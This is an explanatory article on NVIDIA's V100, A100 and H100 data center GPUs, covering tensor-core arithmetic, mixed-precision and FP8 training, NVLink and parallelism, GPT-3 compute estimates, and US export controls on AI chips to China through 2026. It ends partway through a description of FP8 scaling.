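# NVIDIA's data center accelerators from the V100 to the H100

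## How AI chips are measured, and the V100 (2017 to 2020)

The V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) are processors that the American company NVIDIA designed for data centers. AI developers trained many of the best-known large language models on them. All three are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time, which suits it to drawing video game graphics and to neural networks. These three GPUs have no display output.

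For the hardware, running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in large tables, which the chip multiplies by tables representing the input. Training repeats one loop many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chip runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small factor called the learning rate.

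Engineers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), and one TFLOPS is a trillion of them per second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, uses a simple rule to estimate the total for a training run. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the forward pass requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass requires about twice as many operations, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per weight per token. The rule ignores the attention step, in which the model relates tokens to one another, because attention typically takes less than a tenth of the total.

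### What limits the speed

The number of arithmetic units and their clock rate determine a chip's peak speed. The chip can reach that speed only if its memory supplies the units with numbers fast enough. Data center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Even HBM delivers numbers far more slowly than the arithmetic units can use them, so memory speed limits calculations that perform few operations on each number. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so many GPUs have to exchange results, and the links between them can also become a bottleneck.

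A chip's data sheet gives its peak calculation rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves in useful model calculations, and it is often well under half.

The peak also depends on the number format, the way the chip stores each number. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits. FP16, or half precision, uses 16, so FP16 numbers take half the space and half the time to move. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and colleagues, 2018) describes the range and precision lost with the shorter format. An FP16 number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent bits limit the range, and the largest number they allow is 65,504. The fraction bits limit the precision to 1,024 values between any power of two and the next, so neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart just above 1 and 32 apart above 32,768.

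### The tensor core

An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, an operation that engineers call a multiply-add. The V100 kept 5,120 such cores and added 640 tensor cores, circuits that do the same thing to small matrices. NVIDIA (2017), in its white paper *NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPU Architecture*, gives the tensor core's one operation as

D = A × B + C

where each letter stands for a matrix of four rows and four columns. A and B hold FP16 numbers. To produce one entry of D, the core takes a row of A and the matching column of B and multiplies the four pairs. It keeps each product at full precision, without rounding it back to 16 bits. It then adds the four products to the corresponding entry of C, in FP32. There are sixteen entries and each takes four multiply-adds, so the whole operation takes 64, and the core does all 64 in one tick of the clock. For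 a larger multiplication, software cuts the matrices into tiles and feeds each D back in as the next C until the sum is complete.

The advertised peak follows directly:

640 cores × 64 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1.53 billion ticks per second ≈ 125 trillion FLOP per second

The V100's peak of 125 TFLOPS assumes the boost clock of 1.53 GHz, the fastest the chip runs. At the base clock of 1.3 GHz, which Markidis and colleagues also list, the peak is about 107 TFLOPS. NVIDIA also sold slower and faster versions. A later data sheet (NVIDIA, 2019) lists 112 TFLOPS for a V100 on a standard plug-in card and 130 for the V100S.

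The chip before the V100 was the P100, from 2016. Most of the figures below come from the white paper, but the P100's FP16 speed comes from *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*, a set of slides by an NVIDIA engineer, Larkin (2018).

| | P100 | V100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak, ordinary cores | 10.6 TFLOPS | 15.7 TFLOPS | 1.5 |
| FP16 peak | 21 TFLOPS | 125 TFLOPS (tensor cores) | 6 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 16 GB, later also 32 GB | 1 to 2 |
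| Memory bandwidth | 732 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.2 |
| Links to other GPUs, both directions | 160 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 300 W | 1 |

NVIDIA advertised a twelvefold gain for training from the P100 to the V100. It divided the V100's 125 TFLOPS with 16-bit inputs by the P100's 10.6 TFLOPS with 32-bit inputs. When both chips use FP16, the gain is sixfold. The twelvefold figure is fair only if a network that used to need FP32 can train just as well on the V100's tensor cores.

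Arithmetic also ran ahead of memory. Dividing the FP16 peak by the memory bandwidth shows that the P100 had to do about 29 FLOP for every byte it fetched to keep its units busy. The V100 has to do about 139. (Larkin's slides soften this a little: the V100 reached 95% of its memory bandwidth in a standard test and the P100 only 76%, so the delivered gain was nearer 1.5 than 1.2.)

Large matrix multiplications can do enough arithmetic per byte to approach the V100's peak. Multiplying two square FP16 matrices of side n takes 2n³ FLOP. If the chip moves each matrix only once, it moves 6n² bytes, which gives n/3 FLOP per byte. To approach the peak, n must therefore be above roughly 420. Adding two lists of FP16 numbers takes only one FLOP for every six bytes, so the tensor cores don't speed it up.

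Markidis and colleagues' best program for large matrices reached 83 TFLOPS on the V100, two thirds of the chip's peak and about seven times its speed in FP32. Their simple program for multiplying many small matrices reached 4 TFLOPS. The software was only months old in both cases, so these figures are lower bounds on what the chip could do.

### Training in 16 bits

Tensor cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so they were of little use for training unless networks could learn from 16-bit numbers. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make this work. The paper came from the Chinese company Baidu and NVIDIA, and researchers usually cite it under the name of Paulius Micikevicius, who shared the lead. The method runs the forward and backward passes in FP16 and keeps FP32 for three places where 16-bit numbers would cause problems. One is the running total inside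 a matrix multiplication, which the tensor core already holds in FP32. The other two concern gradients and weights.

A gradient of 0.00000001, or 10⁻⁸, is too small for FP16. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, so the example contributes nothing to the weight's update. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a constant, say 1,024, before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient grows by the same factor, so this one becomes about 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. Afterwards the program converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 1,024, which gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁸, an error of about 0.1%.

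FP16 can represent a weight of 1 and an update of 0.0001, but not their sum, because the next value above 1 is about 1.001, so 1.0001 rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. After ten thousand such updates, the weight should have reached 2 but would still be 1. According to Narang and colleagues, this can happen once a weight is about 2,048 times larger than its update. To prevent it, they keep a master copy of every weight in FP32, where the next value above 1 is only about a ten-millionth higher. The program adds each update to the master copy and makes a fresh FP16 copy for the next pass.

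The second copy raises the memory needed for weights by half compared with plain FP32 training. But most memory during training goes to activations, the intermediate results of each layer, and those shrink by half. Overall memory use roughly halved.

The scaling factor must be large enough to keep gradients from rounding to zero but small enough that none exceed 65,504, because larger values become infinities and ruin the weights. Narang and colleagues used fixed factors from 8 to about 32,000, and many of their networks needed no scaling. A worked example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) needed a much larger factor. Without scaling, every gradient in the network's first layer became zero. A factor of 65,536 still left 36% of them at zero, and it took a factor of 2²⁸ to make them all nonzero. Training software now usually adjusts the factor automatically. As *The Hitchhiker's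 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the program checks the gradients for infinities at every step. If it finds one, it skips that update and lowers the factor, and after a run of steps without infinities it raises the factor. BF16, a 16-bit format that NVIDIA added with the A100, has the same range as FP32 and so doesn't need loss scaling, though master weights are still common with it.

*Mixed Precision Training* compared FP32 training with mixed-precision training at identical settings. On six networks that classify photographs, accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and mixed precision was slightly more accurate on five. ResNet-50, for example, scored 75.92% with FP32 and 76.04% with mixed precision. None of the six needed loss scaling.

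Other networks needed loss scaling. An object detector, Multibox SSD, scored 76.9% in FP32 and failed to train in mixed precision without scaling. With a scaling factor of 8, it scored 77.1%. Without scaling, a language model trained on a billion-word dataset followed the FP32 curve for 300,000 steps and then diverged from it. A factor of 128 prevented this. The clearest evidence for keeping master weights in FP32 comes from a Mandarin speech recogniser. About 5% of its gradients were too small for FP16, and updating FP16 weights directly lost 80% of the model's accuracy relative to the FP32 run. With FP32 master weights, it matched that run.

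In the full-size speech tests, mixed precision did somewhat better than FP32. The character error rate fell from 2.20 to 1.99 in English and from 15.82 to 15.01 in Mandarin. Narang and colleagues suggest that rounding may slightly reduce overfitting, but their three FP32 runs of one translation model also differed noticeably from each other, so small gaps between single runs are weak evidence either way. The results do support the more modest conclusion that 16-bit training doesn't reduce accuracy when the safeguards are in place. In 2017 they could not show whether this would hold for much larger models. The largest model the researchers described, the Mandarin one, had 215 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 800 times as many.

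The speed gains were less certain than the accuracy. On the V100, individual operations ran two to six times faster than in FP32, though the gain was smaller where start-up delays dominated. The paper left the speed of whole training runs to later work.

### NVLink

Inside a server, GPUs traditionally exchanged data over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that also serves network cards and disks. NVIDIA introduced NVLink, a direct link between GPUs, with the P100. Each V100 has six of these links, and each link carries 25 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 150 GB/s each way. NVIDIA's headline figure of 300 GB/s is the sum of both directions. Counted the same way, a full-width PCIe 3.0 connection carries 32 GB/s.

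GPUs most often exchange data because each holds a copy of the same model and trains it on a different share of the examples. Before updating the weights, they have to add up their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Programmers call this operation an all-reduce. NVIDIA's *Fast Multi-GPU collectives with NCCL*, an introduction to the company's library for such exchanges, describes the usual method, which is to arrange the GPUs in a ring.

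Suppose eight V100s each hold 1 GB of gradients, which in FP16 means a model of 500 million weights. Each GPU divides its gradients into eight pieces of 125 MB. In each of the first seven steps, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values to the piece it receives. Each GPU then holds one finished piece of the total. In seven more steps, the GPUs pass the finished pieces around until each GPU has all eight. Each GPU has then sent fourteen pieces, or 1.75 GB. With n GPUs, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the data, a formula the cloud company AWS also gives in the documentation for its own AI chips.

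| Connection | Speed in each direction | Time for 1.75 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, advertised speed | 150 GB/s | 12 ms |
| PCIe 3.0, advertised speed | 16 GB/s | 109 ms |
| PCIe 3.0, speed NVIDIA measured between two GPUs | 10.4 GB/s | 168 ms |

These times assume that all six NVLink connections carry data in both directions throughout, that start-up delays are negligible, and that nothing else uses the connection. The arithmetic for 4,096 tokens on such a model takes a V100 about 98 ms at peak speed. If the exchange has to wait for the arithmetic to finish, it adds 12% to the time for each step over NVLink and more than doubles that time over PCIe. In practice the gap is smaller, because GPUs run below their peak and software can start sending gradients while the backward pass is still running.

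The assumption about PCIe is generous. In *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect*, Li, Song and colleagues (2019) tested NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight V100s. On PCIe, bandwidth in group exchanges fell as more GPUs joined, because they shared the links of a tree-shaped network. On NVLink it generally rose, because each additional GPU brought more links. But each V100 has only six NVLink links, too few to reach the seven other GPUs directly, and some pairs use two links for double speed. The DGX-1 therefore has a fast ring of double links, a slower ring of single links, and some pairs with no direct link. Messages between those unlinked pairs had to pass through a third GPU and took about three times as long to start. Groups of five GPUs performed so badly that Li and colleagues advised against using them. NVIDIA later addressed these limits with NVSwitch, a switch chip that lets every GPU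 in a group reach every other at full speed.

### GPT-3 and the GPU-year

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. The model has 174.6 billion weights and its training covered 300 billion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP gives

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

In FP16 the weights alone take up about 350 GB, and the largest V100 holds 32 GB. Brown and colleagues therefore split the model across GPUs, both by dividing individual matrix multiplications and by placing different layers on different GPUs. Both methods add traffic between the chips on top of the gradient exchange.

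One way to compare such a run across chips is to calculate how long a single chip would take. At 125 TFLOPS, one V100 would need 2.5 billion seconds, or 80 years, so the run took at least 80 V100-years. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of AI training, made the same calculation for the V100S, at 130 TFLOPS, and estimated 27,956 GPU-days (77 years) and about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

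The real run took five times as long. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published figures that OpenAI had measured itself. Each V100 averaged 24.6 TFLOPS, a utilisation of just under 20%. With 10,000 GPUs that means 14.8 days, or 148,000 GPU-days, or 405 V100-years. The electricity came to 1,287 megawatt-hours, almost seven times the *Carbontracker* estimate. (The 14.8 days match the total FLOP divided by the speed so exactly that they are probably a calculation and not a reading from a calendar. The measured speed is the figure to rely on.)

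A V100 cannot exceed 15.7 TFLOPS in FP32, so a run that averaged 24.6 TFLOPS per GPU must have done much of its arithmetic in 16 bits. That run was far larger than any of the 2017 experiments.

Some of the other 80% was never available. Markidis and colleagues got only 83 TFLOPS from a single V100 doing nothing but large matrix multiplications. At 83 TFLOPS per GPU, GPT-3 would have taken 120 V100-years to train, or a little over four days on the same 10,000 chips. Traffic between GPUs and steps limited by memory speed are the most likely causes of the remaining loss.

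Google's TPU v3, a chip from the same period, lost less of its peak speed. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found that four large models ran on it at 28% to 39% of its 123 TFLOPS peak, which was nearly identical to the V100's. Those models were much smaller than GPT-3 or used only a small fraction of their weights for each token, so the comparison somewhat favors Google's chip. Still, the two chips differed by up to a factor of two in delivered speed.

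## The A100 (2020 to 2022) and the export limits drawn around it

NVIDIA announced the A100 in May 2020, the month in which OpenAI published GPT-3. With 16-bit inputs its peak is 312 TFLOPS, two and a half times the V100's. The chip has fewer tensor cores than the V100, 432 instead of 640, but each does 256 multiply-adds per tick of the clock where the older core did 64:

432 cores × 256 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1.41 billion ticks per second ≈ 312 trillion FLOP per second

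| | V100 | A100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak, ordinary cores | 15.7 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS | 1.25 |
| 16-bit peak, tensor cores | 125 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 2.5 |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 40 GB, later also 80 GB | 1.25 to 5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s, later 2,039 GB/s | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| NVLink, both directions | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 2 |
| Transistors | 21.1 billion | 54.2 billion | 2.6 |
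| Maximum power | 300 W | 400 W | 1.3 |

Arithmetic throughput again grew faster than memory bandwidth, though by a smaller margin than with the V100. The 40 GB A100 has to do about 200 FLOP for every byte it fetches to keep its tensor cores busy, compared with 139 on the V100. The 80 GB version, which followed in November 2020, lowered that to 153.

Many jobs are too small to fill an A100, so an operator can split one into as many as seven separate GPUs. Each has its own share of the processor, cache and memory, so one customer's program can't slow down another's. On the 40 GB model, the smallest share has 5 GB of memory. Splitting is useful to cloud companies that rent out GPUs for small models, but it doesn't help with training large ones.

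In its technical introduction to the A100, NVIDIA (2020) advertised speeds up to 20 times the V100's for programs written in FP32. Like the twelvefold claim for the V100, this comparison changes more than the chip. A new number format accounts for a factor of ten, and the other factor of two requires half the weights to be zero.

### BF16 and TF32

The A100's tensor cores accept two formats that the V100's did not.

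| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| TF32 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |

BF16, which Google had already used in its own AI chips, is an FP32 number with the last 16 fraction bits cut off. It keeps all eight exponent bits and so almost all of FP32's range. BF16's range extends below 10⁻³⁸, so it can store the gradient of 10⁻⁸ that FP16 rounds to zero, with an error of at most 0.4%. Training in BF16 therefore rarely needs loss scaling. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) reports that image, speech, language and recommendation networks trained in BF16 matched FP32 results without loss scaling.

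BF16 is less precise than FP16. An update smaller than about 0.004 leaves a BF16 weight of 1 unchanged, compared with about 0.0005 for FP16, so the FP32 master copy of the weights matters even more.

TF32 is for programmers who don't want to change their FP32 code. The program still stores its numbers in 32 bits, but the tensor core drops the last 13 fraction bits of each input before multiplying, which leaves 19 bits. The result is in FP32. The peak of 156 TFLOPS is half that of BF16 but higher than the V100's peak even with FP16 inputs. An old FP32 program could therefore run faster on an A100 than one converted to FP16 could on a V100.

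### Sparsity and the 624 TFLOPS figure

The A100's data sheet also lists 624 TFLOPS for 16-bit formats, but this rate applies only when at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a matrix row are zero, which is called a 2:4 pattern.

Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.6, and the inputs they multiply are 2, 3, 4 and 1. The ordinary sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.3. To fit the pattern, software sets the two smallest weights to zero. The chip stores only 0.9 and 0.6, each with a two-bit label for its position. The tensor core uses the labels to select the first and fourth inputs and computes 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. This takes two multiplications instead of four, and the weights take 36 bits instead of 64. The answer is slightly off, and further training of the remaining weights has to correct the error.

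NVIDIA's recipe starts with a network already trained in the ordinary way. Software removes half the weights, then trains the rest a little more. NVIDIA reported virtually no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks, but the speedup applies to running the finished model. The company called methods for speeding up training itself without losing accuracy "an active research area".

Even a network that kept the pattern of zeros from its first training step would not train twice as fast. Of the 6 FLOP per weight per token, two are for the forward pass, two carry gradients back to the previous layer, and two compute the gradients of the weights. The last calculation multiplies inputs by gradients, so zeros among the weights don't speed it up. If the other two ran at double speed, training would take four units of time instead of six, a speedup of 1.5 times. But carrying gradients back uses the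 transposed weight matrix, where a pattern set along the rows usually no longer holds. If only the forward pass ran at double speed, the speedup would be 1.2 times. Ordinary training has no such pattern of zeros, so 312 TFLOPS is the right peak to measure it against.

### Splitting a layer across eight GPUs

Each A100 has twelve NVLink links, twice as many as the V100, at the same 25 GB/s in each direction per link. That gives 300 GB/s each way, or 600 GB/s in NVIDIA's way of counting. In the company's DGX A100 server, eight GPUs connect to six NVSwitch chips, with two links running from every GPU to every switch. Any GPU can thus send at its full 300 GB/s to any other. The slow pairs and awkward groups of five that Li and colleagues found in the older DGX-1 are gone. (NVSwitch itself dates from 2018, when NVIDIA used it to connect sixteen V100s.)

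This makes it practical to split a single layer across all eight GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. Half of a typical language model layer is a pair of matrix multiplications with a simple function between them. Each GPU holds one eighth of the columns of the first matrix and the matching eighth of the rows of the second. It multiplies the full input by its columns, applies the function to the result, and multiplies that by its rows. Each GPU then has a full-size output matrix whose entries are only partial sums, and an all-reduce adds the eight matrices together. The attention half is divided in a similar way. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the GPUs mostly have to wait for them.

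For one layer of GPT-3 and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the table the GPUs must add up takes about 50 MB in a 16-bit format, and each GPU sends 88 MB per all-reduce. At peak speed, the eight GPUs need 8.9 ms for the layer's arithmetic. The four all-reduces take 1.2 ms over NVLink at its advertised speed. Over PCIe 4.0, at 31.5 GB/s, they would take 11.2 ms, longer than the arithmetic. A network between servers, which typically gave each GPU 25 GB/s at the time, would be even slower.

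### Three kinds of parallelism, and GPT-3 again

Eight GPUs are far too few to train the largest models. Mixed-precision training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight to store a 16-bit copy, a gradient, a master copy and the optimizer's two running averages. For GPT-3 that comes to 2.8 TB, the memory of 35 A100s with 80 GB each, before counting activations.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, worked out how to combine tensor parallelism with two other methods. Their largest test used 3,072 A100s and a model with a trillion weights:

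- Tensor parallelism split each layer across the eight GPUs of one server, where NVLink could handle the traffic.
- Pipeline parallelism placed successive layers on 64 different servers. A server only has to pass its output on to the next one, which a slower network can manage.
- Data parallelism ran six copies of this 512-GPU arrangement on different examples and added up their gradients.

A pipeline wastes time at its ends because the last server is idle until the first results arrive. If each copy of the model processes 512 sequences one at a time, a 64-stage pipeline adds 63/512, or about 12%, to the processing time. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this idle time by giving each GPU several smaller, non-adjacent pieces of the model, but this increased traffic between GPUs.

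"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" reports 163 TFLOPS per GPU, or 52% of peak. That figure includes repeated work. To save memory, the program discarded most activations after the forward pass and recalculated them during the backward pass, which raised the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight per token. Counting only useful calculations, utilisation was about 39%, which is still high for a job spread over 3,072 chips.

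Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One A100 running at its peak of 312 TFLOPS would need about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to do that much computation, and a V100 at its peak would need 80 years. Narayanan and colleagues tested a model of GPT-3's size on 1,024 A100s and projected from its speed that full training would take 34 days. That is 95 A100-years in total, so each GPU would average 105 useful TFLOPS, or 34% of its peak.

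OpenAI's own run took 405 V100-years, 4.3 times the GPU time projected for the A100. The A100's higher peak speed explains a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from using a larger share of that peak. The projection is based on measured speed and leaves out crashes and restarts, so the actual gain may be smaller. Even so, better software and faster links clearly contributed a good part of the gain between generations.

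Meta's results with a smaller model were similar. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported 380 tokens per second per GPU when training a 65-billion-weight model on 2,048 A100s. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is 148 TFLOPS per GPU, just under half the peak.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is probably the best-known model reported to have been trained on A100s. OpenAI's technical report deliberately leaves out the hardware, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that the training run used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That would be 6,200 to 6,800 A100-years, about 70 times the projection for GPT-3.

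### The limits of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls since then have aimed to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

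The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both a computing limit and a connection speed limit. A chip reached the computing limit if its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more. Because of this multiplication, a chip doesn't score higher simply by using shorter numbers. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 with 16-bit numbers and 624 × 8 = 4,992 with 8-bit ones. The connection limit was 600 GB/s to other chips, counting both directions, which is the same as the A100's NVLink speed.

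A chip below either limit was legal to sell, and NVIDIA chose to lower the link speed. Within weeks it released the A800 for the Chinese market, an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s. The next-generation equivalent, the H800, was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

| Chip | 16-bit dense peak | Computing power score | NVLink, both directions | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
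| A800 (80 GB) | 312 TFLOPS | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 989 TFLOPS | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

Slowing the links from 600 to 400 GB/s raises the time spent on exchanges in the GPT-3 layer above from 1.2 to 1.8 ms, so the whole layer takes about 6% longer. The H800 slows down more, because its arithmetic is much faster and the exchanges make up a larger share of the time. The same layer takes 27% longer on eight H800s than on eight H100s. Both estimates assume that the arithmetic runs at peak speed, so the real loss would usually be smaller. That is a small handicap for a rule meant to hold back the training of large models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

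BIS closed this route in October 2023 by removing the link speed limit. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the rule covered the A800 and H800. It also set lower limits for chips with a high score per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from getting around it by selling many small, fast chips in place of a big one. A second tier of restrictions began at a score of 2,400.

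NVIDIA responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. This time the company cut arithmetic speed, by about 85% compared with the H100, but kept the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and made the memory even faster. Running at its peak speed, one H20 would need 67 years to train GPT-3, more than twice as long as an A100. It is much better at running finished models, because generating text one token at a time requires few calculations for each byte fetched from memory. The US government stopped H20 exports too, in April 2025, and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

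### Hopper chips and China in 2026

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials refused licenses for such chips by default. Under the new policy, they would judge each application individually if the chip's score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and H100 meet both conditions.

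The exporter has to show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff at that point.

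China then proved more restrictive than the United States. It first approved H200 imports in August, case by case, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

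On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two days later, a new US rule on remote access took effect. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power on the same scale as before, or about 760 H100s. It also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes does not include the January policy on the H200, so at the start of December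 2026 a company could apparently still apply to export Hopper chips to China. But NVIDIA had stopped shipping them, and Beijing was letting in only small numbers.

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is hard to replace and that China could use it for military AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, argued that renting chips abroad should not be a way around limits on buying them. NVIDIA's main objection is commercial and strategic. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January the US government had made a similar argument for H200 sales, which Under Secretary Jeffrey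 Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In 2026, Beijing turned away most of the American chips on offer to create demand for Chinese ones, which weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China tied to American technology. The export controls also leak. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow into China. Chips are still scarce there, however. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

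## The H100's design: 8-bit training, faster links and protected computation

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, about half a year before the first export limits. With 16-bit inputs its peak is 989 TFLOPS, 3.2 times the A100's. (NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOPS on its product page, but that is the sparse figure.) Each of its 528 tensor cores does 512 multiply-adds per tick, twice as many as the A100's:

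528 cores × 512 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1.83 billion ticks per second ≈ 989 trillion FLOP per second

The H100 also accepts 8-bit floating-point numbers, or FP8, at double that rate.

| | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 640 | 432 | 528 |
| FP32 peak, ordinary cores | 15.7 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS | 67 TFLOPS |
| 16-bit dense peak | 125 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
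| FP8 dense peak | none | none | 1,979 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Transistors | 21.1 billion | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W |
| 16-bit TFLOPS per watt | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| 16-bit FLOP per byte of memory traffic | 139 | 153 | 295 |
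| GPT-3 on one chip at 16-bit peak | 80 years | 32 years | 10 years |

From the V100 to the H100, peak 16-bit throughput grew 7.9 times but memory bandwidth only 3.7 times, so larger matrices are needed to keep the tensor cores busy. When multiplying two square FP16 matrices, each side must now be nearly 890 elements long, compared with 420 on the V100. Power rose 2.3 times, so peak 16-bit throughput per watt improved 3.4 times.

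NVIDIA advertised a sixfold gain over the A100, which its technical introduction to the chip breaks down into four factors (NVIDIA, 2022). The H100 has 132 processor groups, each with four tensor cores, while the A100 has 108 (a factor of 1.22). Each tensor core does twice as much work per clock cycle (2), the clock is faster (1.3), and FP8 doubles the rate again (2). Multiplied together, these give 6.3. As with the V100's twelvefold claim, part of the gain depends on a shorter number format, and without FP8 the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100.

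### Two 8-bit formats

Eight bits allow only 256 patterns, too few for one format to offer both the range that gradients need and the precision that weights need. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines two formats, named after their numbers of exponent and fraction (or mantissa) bits.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap just above 1 | Usual use |
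|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 | Weights and activations |
| E5M2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 | Gradients |

E5M2 is FP16 with the last eight fraction bits cut off. Unlike conventional floating-point formats, E4M3 has no code for infinity, and the bit patterns this frees raise its largest value from 240 to 448.

Even E5M2 covers too little range for some networks if every table of numbers (or tensor) uses the same scale. Loss scaling is therefore not enough, and each tensor gets its own factor. NVIDIA's name for the software and tensor core features that handle this is the transformer engine. NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling* describes the simplest version:

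1. The software finds the largest absolute value in the tensor, say 0.02.
2. It divides the format's maximum by that value to get the scale. For E4M3 this is 448 / 0.02 = 22,400.
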